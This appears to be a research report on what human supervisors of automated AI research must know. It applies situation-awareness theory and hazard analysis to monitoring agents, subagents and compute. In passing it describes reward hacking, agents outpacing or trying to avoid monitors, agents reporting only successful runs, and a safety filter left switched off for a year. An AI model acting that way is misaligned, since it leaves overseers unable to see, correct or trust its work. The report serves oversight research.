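# Situation awareness requirements for human supervisors of automated AI research

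## What do situation awareness and an automated AI research pipeline mean?

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of the things around them that matter for their task. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, usually applies the term to pilots, air traffic controllers and soldiers, who have to act on a situation as it changes. An automated AI research pipeline is the series of steps that produces new AI systems, from choosing an idea to testing it and reporting the result, with AI systems doing much of the work. At the leading AI companies, AI systems now write most of the code and run a growing share of the experiments, while people set priorities and approve results. These people are the supervisors, and each is responsible for directing, approving or stopping some part of the research.

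### Situation awareness

The most common definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending what they mean, and projecting "their status in the near future".

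Each of those verbs names a level. Perception (level 1) means having the facts. A controller needs the identity, position, altitude, speed and heading of every aircraft in the sector. Comprehension (level 2) means combining those facts in light of one's goals, so that the controller sees that three of the aircraft are likely to come closer to each other than the rules allow. Projection (level 3) means foreseeing what comes next, such as which airspace will be free for rerouting them and where other conflicts may develop. The border between comprehension and projection is not sharp, since "likely to come closer" is already a prediction, and Endsley and Rodgers list projected separation between aircraft under level 3.

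Perceiving information is often easier than integrating it. A novice may perceive as much as an experienced controller and still fail to put it together. Endsley and Rodgers cite a 1993 investigation of controllers' operational errors in which 14 percent of the errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display, a failure of perception. In 47 percent, controllers had the data on the screen but used it inappropriately, a failure of comprehension or projection. Errors in this second group tended to be less severe, and a better display would not have prevented most of them.

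The goals of the job determine which elements matter, so awareness does not require knowing everything. The importance of each element also shifts. Weather, for example, is a minor concern on a clear day. But Endsley and Rodgers insist that a secondary element never becomes irrelevant, because a person needs some awareness of it to notice when it becomes important. They describe a near-collision between two airliners, a DC-10 and an L-1011. The air traffic controller knew that the two might conflict, but became absorbed in less important tasks, stopped following them and did not mention the problem to the controller who took over. One of the pilots swerved at the last minute, and the manoeuvre injured twenty-four people.

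That controller had situation awareness and then lost it. This can happen because situation awareness is the state of a person's knowledge at a given moment. Human factors researchers often call the process of gaining it situation assessment. For a controller, that process includes scanning displays, listening to the radio, asking questions, and going through a checklist with the outgoing controller at a change of shift. A person can go through the whole process and still know little, for example by opening every log file without understanding any of them.

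Situation awareness is also separate from the decision that follows it. Well-trained controllers decide badly when their picture of the situation is wrong, and a beginner may see what is happening without knowing how to respond. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), an article on the testing of military systems, describes the link as probabilistic. Good awareness raises the chance of a good decision but does not guarantee one, so the article warns against inferring an operator's awareness from performance alone. The same caution applies to research, where a supervisor may approve a sound experiment by luck rather than because they understood it.

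AI researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. This report does not use the term in that sense.

### The vocabulary of AI research

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Computers set the parameters in a training run by repeatedly feeding the model data, measuring how far its output is from a target, and adjusting the numbers slightly. A large language model first learns to predict text this way.

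Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, and a scoring procedure grades each attempt. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the researchers want, and models sometimes learn to get high scores in ways nobody intended, which is called reward hacking. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually a set of scored tasks. "Run" on its own can mean one execution of a training job, an evaluation or a smaller experiment.

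All of them consume compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Compute is scarce and easy to redirect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, reports, for example, that OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model in August 2026. Over the following week, the chips allotted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models. A supervisor who knows only that a project has slowed down does not yet know what its chips are being used for instead.

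Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes an agent as a system that runs on a large language model and has both a goal and the tools to pursue it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question, an agent plans, breaks the goal into steps, calls databases or writes and executes code, and corrects errors along the way. It can also start subagents, which each take on part of the job, often in parallel. One instruction from a person can therefore start many processes, some of which follow instructions that another agent wrote. OpenAI counts both agents and subagents when it measures how many agents a researcher has running at once.

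### The six phases of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines AI research and development as the activities that go into developing and improving AI systems, including safety and security research as well as work on capabilities. It uses "automation" to mean anything from asking a model for hypotheses to handing the whole process to teams of artificial researchers.

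The research group Epoch AI developed a finer description by borrowing an idea from labour economics. The O\*NET database breaks about a thousand American occupations into tasks, but its entries are too coarse to describe the work of an AI laboratory in much detail. One task it lists for computer scientists is, roughly, solving problems that involve hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since used the same scheme to sort its researchers' use of agents, and labels the categories decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The categories form a cycle more than a line, because the results of one experiment affect the choice of the next.

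Deciding means choosing what to work on, which projects to continue and where the compute goes. People make most of these decisions. OpenAI says that people there set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning accounts for a minimal fraction of the text that the company's agents produce, but this is weak evidence that agents have little influence on decisions, because a decision takes few words. Agents can also advise. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

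The design phase turns a chosen topic into a definite research idea and an engineering specification. An agent can propose hypotheses and draft the specification, while a person decides what the experiment is for. The closest large-scale evidence on this division of work is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of those about how to do it. The agent also did more work per instruction for people with more expertise, so the people best able to judge the work may be the ones who leave the most of it to the agent. The sessions cover coding in general, so they are only a rough guide to AI laboratories.

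Building means writing code and assembling datasets, and agents do most of this work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers at Google review the code after AI has generated it. People specify what the code should achieve, check it, and accept or reject it. Researchers also increasingly train and test models on material that other models generated.

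Epoch AI divides the run phase into monitoring training runs and evaluations and repairing them when they go wrong, maintaining large chip clusters, and keeping finished models available to users. At OpenAI, agents have taken on a notably larger share of the monitoring during 2026, and they are also good at troubleshooting. Several OpenAI teams saw attendance fall at their office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. People still decide whether a system goes ahead. They also still have reason to monitor the largest training runs, which require rules of thumb and improvised corrections. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI handles that work.

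Analysis requires more human judgement. Agents draw the graphs and look for patterns across many runs, and a person judges what a result shows and whether it merits further work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which includes choosing experiments, interpreting results and finding the next idea. By that division, building and running are mostly engineering, and the parts people still do are mostly research.

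Communication covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. An agent can write up an experiment or report on its progress, while people read the reports, question them and are accountable for the decisions that follow. Epoch AI raises the possibility that some of these tasks will disappear, because AI systems may not need a memo of key takeaways if they can pass information to each other in other ways. But people who did not do the work also use memos to learn about it. If agents stop writing memos because no agent needs them, supervisors lose a source of awareness, and there may be no problem in the research to alert them to the loss.

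### How much of a task is automated

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. These ratings are unrelated to the three levels of situation awareness.

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing of value | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work, in the same way as before |
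| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Makes the judgement calls and joins the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI rates individual tasks, so no single number describes a laboratory. The same project can have a 1 for choosing its topic and a 4 for writing its code. Epoch AI also calls its ratings quite subjective. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. It falls somewhere around 3 or 4 on this scale.

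*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that came close to 5 in most phases. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. The human operators were not supposed to write code, fix faults or edit papers, but they still made some of the decisions, since they provided the hardware, budgets and research topics. The agents kept a ledger that tied 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Because most of the experiments used fairly small models, other agents or people could check the results by running the code. Research on the largest models is much harder to repeat, because one training run can take a lot of compute.

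For supervision, the important change happens between ratings 2 and 4. At rating 2, a person drives the work, reviews all of it, and learns most of what they need to know along the way. At rating 4, the person sees the request and the output, and knows about the steps in between only if they are informed or go and look.

### What approval has to rest on

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as a person understanding the process and exercising informed control over it so that it produces the desired outputs. They call the understanding a state and the control an act, a distinction close to Endsley's between awareness and decision. Approval alone is therefore a poor sign of oversight, because control counts only to the extent that knowledge informs it. They also distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight that takes place. A company may employ people who could understand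 an experiment but, to save money or time, never have them look at it.

Endsley's levels define what that understanding includes. No known published analysis has worked this out for AI research, but her definition is easy to apply to a single case. Suppose an agent proposes a large training run and a supervisor must decide whether to approve it. Perception would mean knowing which model the run will train, which agents prepared the run, how much compute it will take and who asked for it. Comprehension would mean knowing why the agents chose this run over the alternatives and what the smaller experiments behind it actually showed. Projection would mean having some idea of what the trained model will be able to do and what the agents are likely to propose next. The supervisor can approve the run without knowing any of this. What must a person know at each level for their approval of AI-run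 research to be informed?

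## Whose awareness is required, and how are the requirements worked out?

What a person needs to know depends on what they have to decide. Someone who approves a large training run needs different facts from someone who judges whether an agent's odd command was harmless, and a list of everything worth knowing about a laboratory would help neither. Human factors researchers draw up shorter lists with a method called goal-directed task analysis. The analyst interviews people who do a job, works out their goals and the decisions each goal involves, and then asks what a person needs to know to make each decision.

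### From goals to requirements

Endsley and Rodgers used the method to study en route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports. They first redrew an existing catalogue of controllers' tasks as diagrams, then interviewed eight controllers who were teaching at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City. Each controller saw a re-creation of one or two real incidents to jog their memory, then spent ninety minutes going through one or more major tasks, such as keeping aircraft apart. The analysts asked about goals and decisions, and especially about how controllers combined pieces of information, which they could not learn from existing documents.

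The analysts turned each interview into a breakdown of goals, subgoals, decisions and information, and the controller came back for another ninety minutes to correct it. People tend to generalise when they describe their own work, so the analysts also went through seven recorded simulations of about half an hour each, looking for anything the interviews had missed. All eight controllers then reviewed the full draft.

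The finished analysis has one overall goal, flight safety, and three main goals under it: avoiding conflicts, providing flight service, and handling disturbances such as storms and equipment faults. To avoid conflicts, a controller has to assess the separation between aircraft, including whether the vertical separation meets the limits. The table below lists the information needed to answer that vertical separation question, sorted by the levels in Endsley and Rodgers' summary list.

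| Level | What the controller needs to know |
|---|---|
| Projection | The vertical distance between the aircraft further along their routes |
| Comprehension | The vertical distance between them now, and how accurate the altitude readings are |
| Perception | Each aircraft's current altitude, assigned altitude, and rate of climb or descent |

The analyst works from the top of this table to the bottom. The controller cares about the future distance and needs the altitude readings because that distance depends on them. An analyst who started from the radar display would list whatever the display shows.

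For the same reason, Endsley and Rodgers left technology out of the analysis as far as they could. They recorded what controllers would ideally like to know, even if no existing equipment could supply it, and ignored how the information arrives. They also left out fixed knowledge, such as rules and procedures. They did not rank the goals, so their list does not show what a controller should look at first when two goals compete.

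*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) is a more recent example and covers a much smaller job, bringing a ship into one wharf at Trois-Rivières, on the Saint Lawrence. A ship can take up to thirty minutes to stop, so pilots have to plan each move well ahead. The researchers interviewed eight pilots for one to two hours each, using navigation maps and a video of the docking, and gave them the draft analysis to correct. They found 8 main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 information requirements: 80 for perception, 26 for comprehension and 10 for projection.

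A pilot turning the ship into the basin, for instance, has to perceive the wind, the current, the ship's speed and its engine power. Comprehension means knowing how the wind and current will affect the ship's drift, and projection means knowing the speed and position to expect at the turn. Pilots coming downstream used two quite different strategies for docking, yet their main goals and information requirements were similar. This suggests that a list of requirements based on goals can remain useful in AI research, where methods change quickly.

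Haffaci and colleagues did not keep technology entirely out of their requirements. They include the electronic chart display among the perception requirements, although it is a source of information rather than something a pilot needs to know. An analyst in a laboratory could easily make the same mistake by listing "access to the agents' logs" as an awareness requirement.

### Five roles in AI research

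At least five kinds of people supervise automated AI research. A researcher gives agents their tasks and judges their results. A research lead divides compute among projects. Safety and monitoring staff deal with agents' suspicious behaviour. At OpenAI, for example, an AI monitor reviews coding agents' sessions after they end and sends suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). An executive decides whether to scale up or release a model. An embedded outside assessor, who works for an independent organisation but has much of an employee's access, judges whether the company's safeguards do what it claims.

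The next table is this report's own goal-directed task analysis of these roles, based on published descriptions of the work, not interviews. Each row gives one goal, one decision and one requirement per level. A full analysis would find many more.

| Role | Main goal | Key decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher directing agents | Get a reliable answer to a research question | Accept a result, or redirect the agents | Which runs the agents started, changed or abandoned | Whether the experiment answers the question | What the agents will try next without new instructions |
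| Research lead allocating compute | Put scarce compute where it is worth most | Extend, shrink or end a project | How much compute each project is using, and at whose request | What the project's results show compared with the alternatives | What another month of compute would probably produce |
| Safety and monitoring staff | Catch and contain harmful actions in time | Close a flagged case, escalate it or stop the agent | What the agent did, and with what permissions | Whether it was authorised work, a mistake or an attempt to avoid control | What the agent could reach or change before anyone stops it |
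| Executive who decides to scale or release | Develop stronger systems without outrunning the safeguards | Scale up, release or hold back a model | The latest test results and unresolved incidents | Whether the safeguards match what the model can do | What the next model will be able to do, and whether safeguards will be ready |
| Embedded outside assessor | Give outsiders an accurate account of the company's controls | Support, qualify or dispute the company's claims | Which systems, records and staff the assessor has and has not seen | Whether the evidence supports the claims | How soon a new model or policy will make the findings out of date |

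The reasoning in the research lead's row starts with the decision whether to extend a project. To decide, the lead needs to judge whether another month of compute would be worth it, which requires a forecast of what the project will produce. That forecast depends on what the results so far mean, which in turn depends on facts such as which runs finished and what they cost.

Several roles need some of the same facts for different purposes. If a run stops overnight, a research lead may be concerned about wasted chips, while monitoring staff may need to know whether an agent stopped it and on whose authority. A dashboard that shows both the same line of text could therefore leave one of them uninformed.

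The method also has to change for AI research. Endsley and Rodgers could leave out rules and procedures because a controller learns them once and they rarely change during a shift. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent knowledge can change overnight. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) that a model upgrade changes an agent's behaviour at once, while the monitors remain calibrated to the previous model. Exceptions to agents' permissions also accumulate over time. A supervisor therefore also has to keep track of what an agent is allowed to do and what the monitor can catch.

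A proper analysis would need interviews inside AI companies, with several people in each role and a second session to correct the draft. An analysis of docking one ship at one wharf produced 116 requirements, so the fifteen in the table can only be a small sample. Real incidents could prompt interviewees' memories, as they did for the controllers, and records of agents' sessions could replace the recorded simulations. Analysts should also watch people at work. Haffaci and colleagues could not do so during the pandemic, and they warn that pilots may have left out knowledge they could not put into words. The study included only highly experienced pilots, who may attend to different things from newer ones.

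Lack of experience is a harder problem. The ship pilots had done their job for an average of 13.9 years and the controllers had been fully qualified for an average of 6.2 years, but nobody has directed large groups of research agents for that long. Experts can describe the information they have learned to use, but people in a new job may not know what they are missing. Analysts could partly make up for this by studying cases in which the agents surprised their supervisors and asking what would have warned them.

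The interviews would also have to establish people's actual goals. The executive's goal in the table includes safeguards. An executive who mainly wants to meet a release date would need different information, and goal-directed task analysis would not show that the goal itself was the problem.

### Starting from accidents

Hazard analysis avoids this difficulty by starting from the outcomes that an organisation must prevent. It was not yet part of AI companies' published practice in mid-2025. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

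Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from safety engineering to a generic company that uses an AI coding agent internally. Of these, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) leads most directly to information requirements. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, such as the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, and then lists hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. One of the study's eight hazards is that agents act faster than the people and monitors overseeing them can detect a problem and intervene.

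The analyst then maps the control structure. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, acts on something and receives feedback from it. Safety staff, for instance, can stop an agent, and they rely on reports of what it is doing. For each action, the analyst considers four ways it could cause a hazard: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for causes. If safety staff stop an agent after the damage is done, the reason may be a slow approval procedure or a warning that was delayed in a queue.

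STPA's counterpart to situation awareness is the "process model", the internal picture that every controller has of the thing it controls. Many of the accident scenarios begin with a picture that is wrong or out of date, and feedback keeps the picture accurate. Asking what feedback a controller needs is therefore close to asking what a supervisor must be aware of, except that a controller can be software as well as a person.

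The methods produce different requirements. In the table of roles, monitoring staff need to know what an agent did. Hazard analysis adds that they need to know it early enough to contain the harm. In the published descriptions that Carlucci and colleagues used, the companies that give a figure put human review about thirty minutes after an interaction ends. Some agents work alone for a day, so a person may not see a problem until long after it began.

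Hazard analysis also covers how information reaches people, which goal-directed task analysis deliberately ignores. Carlucci and colleagues count it as a hazard if critical monitoring data reach people only through automated filters. The matching requirement is that people can access the data in a form that no automated system alone has selected or interpreted.

Their most important finding for executives comes from another of the three methods, reconstructing a company's intended controls from published safety frameworks, reports and laws. They listed 21 control relationships, with the controller, action and feedback for each. For people who review agents' code, the feedback specified in these sources is the code change, an AI reviewer's comments and security test results. The feedback entry is "absent" for five relationships, including the executive's decision to scale up, the decision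 to let staff use a model internally before a full audit, and the power to pause or restrict a model. The sources also don't identify who holds that last power.

The public record is thus most detailed on people who check single actions, and least detailed on those who decide where the research goes. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have undisclosed arrangements, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports a similar gap at Google DeepMind, where it remains unclear which body can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Nobody can work out what people need to know for a decision until someone identifies who makes it.

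Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents and did not confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice. They used a language model to generate about 250 accident scenarios and then to group them, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. Other analysts could also draw the control structure differently.

Hazard analysis cannot replace the analysis of goals, either. None of the eight hazards covers a research lead who misreads a sound result and funds the wrong project. The requirements for directing research well have to come from the analysis of goals. Hazard analysis is better at finding the requirements for containing the research, especially how fast information must travel and who must receive it.

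### Does one person have to hold the whole picture?

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which each member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. Members do not necessarily need to be aware of everything, but each must hold their own part. If the executive does not know about a failed safety test, it does not help that an engineer knows. Shared situation awareness is narrower, and means that members have the same understanding of the elements they all need. In the table of roles, whether the safeguards match the model's abilities matters to monitoring staff, the executive and the outside assessor, so all three should have the same understanding of it.

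*State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, by Stanton, Salmon and Walker, describes two additions to this account. Eduardo Salas and colleagues made communication the critical component, because what one team member tells another changes what both notice and how they interpret it. Shu and Furuta added "mutual awareness", an understanding of each other's activities, beliefs and intentions. A laboratory's requirements would then cover colleagues as well as agents. Monitoring staff, for instance, would need to know when a research team is about to give its agents wider permissions.

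Stanton and colleagues themselves favour a more radical view, distributed situation awareness, in which awareness belongs to a whole system of people and machines and arises from their interactions. Members need compatible understandings of a situation, each suited to a different task, rather than identical ones. They maintain these through "transactions", in which one member or device passes information to another. Two pilots who hear the same instruction from air traffic control will interpret it differently, because one is flying the aircraft and the other is monitoring the flight.

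Machines count as part of the system too. Stanton and colleagues give the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The aircraft's systems lost the correct airspeed and the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why. A list of what the pilots failed to notice would leave out what happened in the aircraft's systems.

An automated research pipeline fits this description well, since agents and their logs hold most of the detailed information. The distributed view changes the form of a requirement from "the reviewer must know X" to "X must get from this source to the reviewer before the decision". Carlucci and colleagues describe a case where the difference matters. A person deciding whether to accept an agent's code has to combine the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules, and the monitor's risk score. But the monitor runs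 after the session ends, so its score may reach the reviewer only once the code is already in use.

The weakness of the distributed view is that a system can hold information that no person has. Suppose the logs contain clear evidence that an evaluation is broken, and nobody has read them. The pipeline as a whole arguably has the information, but no supervisor can act on it. Chan and colleagues define oversight as a person's understanding and informed control, and by that standard the logs contribute nothing to oversight until someone with authority learns what they contain. The distributed view is therefore useful for tracing where information is and where it gets stuck, but not for judging when supervision is adequate.

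Neither view requires anyone to know every fact. Perception can be spread across many people and monitors. Comprehension and projection are harder to divide because they require someone to put the facts together for each decision. An executive can leave keeping track of individual runs to others, but has to understand what the runs collectively show about the model. A small group could share that work if its members compared their conclusions before deciding.

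Someone also has to watch for changes that people in any single role would miss. Carlucci and colleagues observe that code reviewers judge each change separately, and that the published sources name nobody who keeps the policies on agents' access up to date. Each exception to those policies could be reasonable, yet together they could give agents far more freedom than anyone intended. The company could miss this trend even if every reviewer were fully aware of their own decisions.

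Stanton and colleagues conclude that no single theory of situation awareness is best. Individual accounts suit stable tasks with accepted standards, and system accounts suit less predictable work spread over many people. AI research includes both kinds of work. Checking an agent's command against a written rule is a stable task, and a list of requirements for one person is enough. Choosing a research direction has no agreed right answer and depends on information from across the company.

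### The charge of circularity

Some human factors researchers doubt that situation awareness explains anything. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted that the term describes something real but warned against treating it as a cause. An investigator might say that an operator lost awareness because of complacency, then cite the loss of awareness as evidence of the complacency. This reasoning is circular and doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix.

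In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued more broadly that concepts such as complacency, their main example, replace one label with another, cannot be shown to be false, and are applied to situations they were never meant for. They proposed that researchers focus more on how people perform and less on states of mind they can only infer.

The practical danger is that operators will be blamed for what they missed. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) argues that a "loss of situation awareness" is merely the difference between what an operator knew then and what an investigator knows now. After an accident, anyone can find a fact that the operator missed. He describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths. By his account, 85 percent of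 the reports produced by Australia's transport safety investigators in 1996 referred to such a loss.

Endsley published three replies in 2015. *Situation awareness: Operationally necessary and scientifically grounded* appeared in the same journal volume as Dekker's article. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, she argues that the criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings of it, and points to what the research has produced, including information displays, automated systems and training. Her model separates awareness from decisions, so researchers can measure awareness without looking at the outcome.

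Later evidence supports her on this point. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a reply to more recent critics, cites Endsley's 2021 review of 243 studies. Among the studies that used objective measures of awareness, 89 percent found that the measures predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46, or about a fifth of the variation in performance. That correlation is strong enough to make awareness worth measuring, and it would be much stronger if awareness were only another name for success.

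These results do not resolve Dekker's complaint about accident investigations. Situation awareness is a sound concept in a study because researchers can test what people know independently of how well they perform. After an accident there is usually no such measurement, and investigators infer the lack of awareness from the bad result, so it is circular to then explain the result by that lack.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, agree with Dekker about blame but want to keep the concept, so they argue that systems lose awareness and individuals do not. They discuss a collision at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, which killed eleven train passengers. The official investigation focused on the truck driver, who did not respond to the warning lights in time. Prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him. He had driven the route once a week for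 seven years without meeting a train. Salmon and colleagues found that reports of earlier near misses had not circulated, that the risk assessment had not raised enough concern about the crossing, and that features of the site hid the approaching train.

Their general answer to the circularity charge is weak. They say the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property of systems, which explains no more than "complacency" did. Their account of the crossing is much better because it identifies which information failed to reach which people. People can check whether those failures happened and repair them. In a commentary on Endsley's model, Flach (2015) favours a similar shift of attention, treating mind and situation as a single system.

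Given this criticism, a company should set its requirements for supervisors of AI research before anything goes wrong and tie each one to a decision, so that an investigator cannot pick out a missing fact afterwards and claim the supervisor should have known it. It should also specify in each requirement who must supply the information. Then, if an executive scales up a model without knowing that a safety test failed, an investigator can check whether anyone was responsible for telling them.

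## What must supervisors know about the agents and experiments that are running?

The facts a supervisor must perceive in an AI laboratory include which agents and runs are active, who is responsible for them, what they are using and what they have permission to do. A supervisor can know all of this without knowing whether an experiment was worth running. Air traffic controllers get many of the equivalent facts from radar, which can detect an aircraft even if its crew reports nothing. A laboratory, by contrast, depends mostly on records its own software creates, so an agent that leaves no record goes unnoticed until someone looks for it another way.

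Supervisors have a lot to keep track of. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of eight running hours each, or 24.8 agent-hours, for every workday of human labour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. That is about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The figure doesn't measure output, since an agent can run for hours and produce little. Before June, the company's research agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, so the ratio more than tripled in about two and a half months.

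Use also varies widely around the average. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, while those of a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of researchers running four or more agents at once is also growing.

At the average ratio, a person who spent the whole day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour an agent ran. Supervisors therefore have to get most of their facts from records and alerts, even before accounting for limits on attention.

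### Eleven facts and how fresh they must be

Supervisors need information recent enough that its age, plus the time they take to decide and act, is less than the time a problem takes to cause damage. Suppose an agent launches a run that could use up a project's monthly budget in six hours. If the research lead typically needs two hours to read a message and stop the run, an hourly report on compute leaves a margin of three hours, while a daily report may arrive after the budget is gone.

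Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied how people oversee agents, counts sufficient observation and timely intervention among the four components of effective oversight. It argues that people need to be able to act before small divergences become serious failures. Some damage happens too fast for anyone to intervene. An agent with permission to change a shared dataset could ruin it in seconds, before any report reached a person. Someone therefore has to examine such permissions before granting them.

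No known published source lists these facts for AI research. The table below is based on a goal-directed task analysis of the five roles described earlier. Its time limits are estimates that would need to be corrected through interviews in a real laboratory.

| Fact | How fresh it must be | Decision that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every active run and agent, including agents that other agents started | Under a minute for monitoring staff, daily for a research lead | Stopping an agent: staff stop one and leave its subagents running |
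| Owner, meaning a named person who answers for the run | Correct at the start and after every handover | Closing a flagged case: staff have nobody to ask whether the agent had authority |
| Purpose | Correct at the start and whenever the agent changes course | Extending a project: the lead mistakes a safety test for work on a stronger model |
| Model, including the exact version | Before a new version starts work | Relying on a monitor: staff trust one that they calibrated to an older model |
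| Data that the run reads or trains on | Before the run starts and at every change | Accepting a result: the researcher does not notice test questions in the training data |
| Compute in use and used so far | Hourly, or within minutes for the largest runs | Allocating compute: the lead learns of an overrun after the chips have done the work |
| Permissions | Before any change takes effect | Containing an agent: staff do not know which systems to protect |
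| Stage, such as pilot, full training or evaluation | At every change of stage | Scaling up: the executive gets the request when the work is already under way |
| Changes since the last check | At every check and change of shift | Renewing an approval: the run is no longer the one that the supervisor examined |
| Stopped and failed runs, with the reason | The same day, or within minutes if nobody knows who stopped a run | Accepting a result: the researcher sees one success and none of the failures |
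| Share of activity that no record covers | Weekly, and immediately after someone finds a gap | Vouching for a safeguard: an executive or assessor takes missing data for good behaviour |

Supervisors can easily misread compute figures if they don't know what each experiment is for. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in July and August 2026, but it continued to run experiments on Astra-class models during that time. Most of that computing, measured by the chips allotted, was for testing new safety and security measures. A research lead who saw only the model's name and the number of chips could have concluded that staff were ignoring the pause.

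Supervisors need to know about failed runs because an agent can easily try many versions of an experiment. If a method has no real effect but each test has a 5 percent chance of appearing to succeed, the chance of at least one apparent success in twenty independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A supervisor who knows that the other nineteen runs failed will at least ask for a repeat, but has no reason for suspicion if the agent reports only the successful one.

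The record should have a separate entry for what has changed since each supervisor last looked, because people are bad at comparing from memory. A supervisor who opens the same page of forty runs each morning is unlikely to notice that one has moved to a new dataset overnight. Because the entry depends on when each person last looked, a lead who checks weekly and a member of the monitoring staff who checks hourly would see different lists of changes for the same run.

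### Agents that start agents

Agents delegate to subagents, which are harder for a supervisor to list than the agents people started. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes agents that hand dozens of separate tasks to subagents. If a researcher starts four agents and each of them starts six more, 28 agents are running. If each of the 24 subagents also starts six, the total rises to 172.

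Supervisors need to be able to trace the links between people, agents and subagents in both directions. Monitoring staff who find a subagent behaving oddly have to trace it up to the person who set the original task, because only that person can explain what they wanted. A researcher who cancels a task has to trace it down to its subagents, because a subagent may keep running after the agent that started it has finished. Even a complete list of running agents is not enough for either purpose if it doesn't show who or what started each one.

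Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a record with such links. They want companies to log every use of compute so that outsiders can verify whether a company has slowed its work on more capable models. For each research job, the log would list the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window, and the code and datasets. It would also link to the agent that started the job and to every job and agent that the job started. Each monitoring job would link to the work it monitors, so a supervisor could find unmonitored work by looking for entries that no monitoring job links to.

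The design would supply much of the table above, but it is meant to account for compute and leaves out other information supervisors need. It has no fields for permissions, the stage of a run, or whether the run failed. Entries for a company's internal use of its models list an API key, a credential that a program uses to identify itself, instead of an owner. Several people and agents may share a key, so monitoring staff would need another record to find someone to call. The log would also keep no transcript where a company has promised not to retain the data, so a supervisor could see how much text a model processed but could not read it.

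### Why a list of known runs is not enough

Even a complete record of known runs leaves out the runs and systems that nobody has listed. From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter that Anthropic designed to catch help with biological weapons was not running on the system contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people held 133 million conversations on that system. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), a setting for internal tests had turned off both the filter and the labels that would have sent suspicious conversations to a human reviewer. Staff received no warnings from the system, as would also have happened if the filter had been working and every conversation had been harmless.

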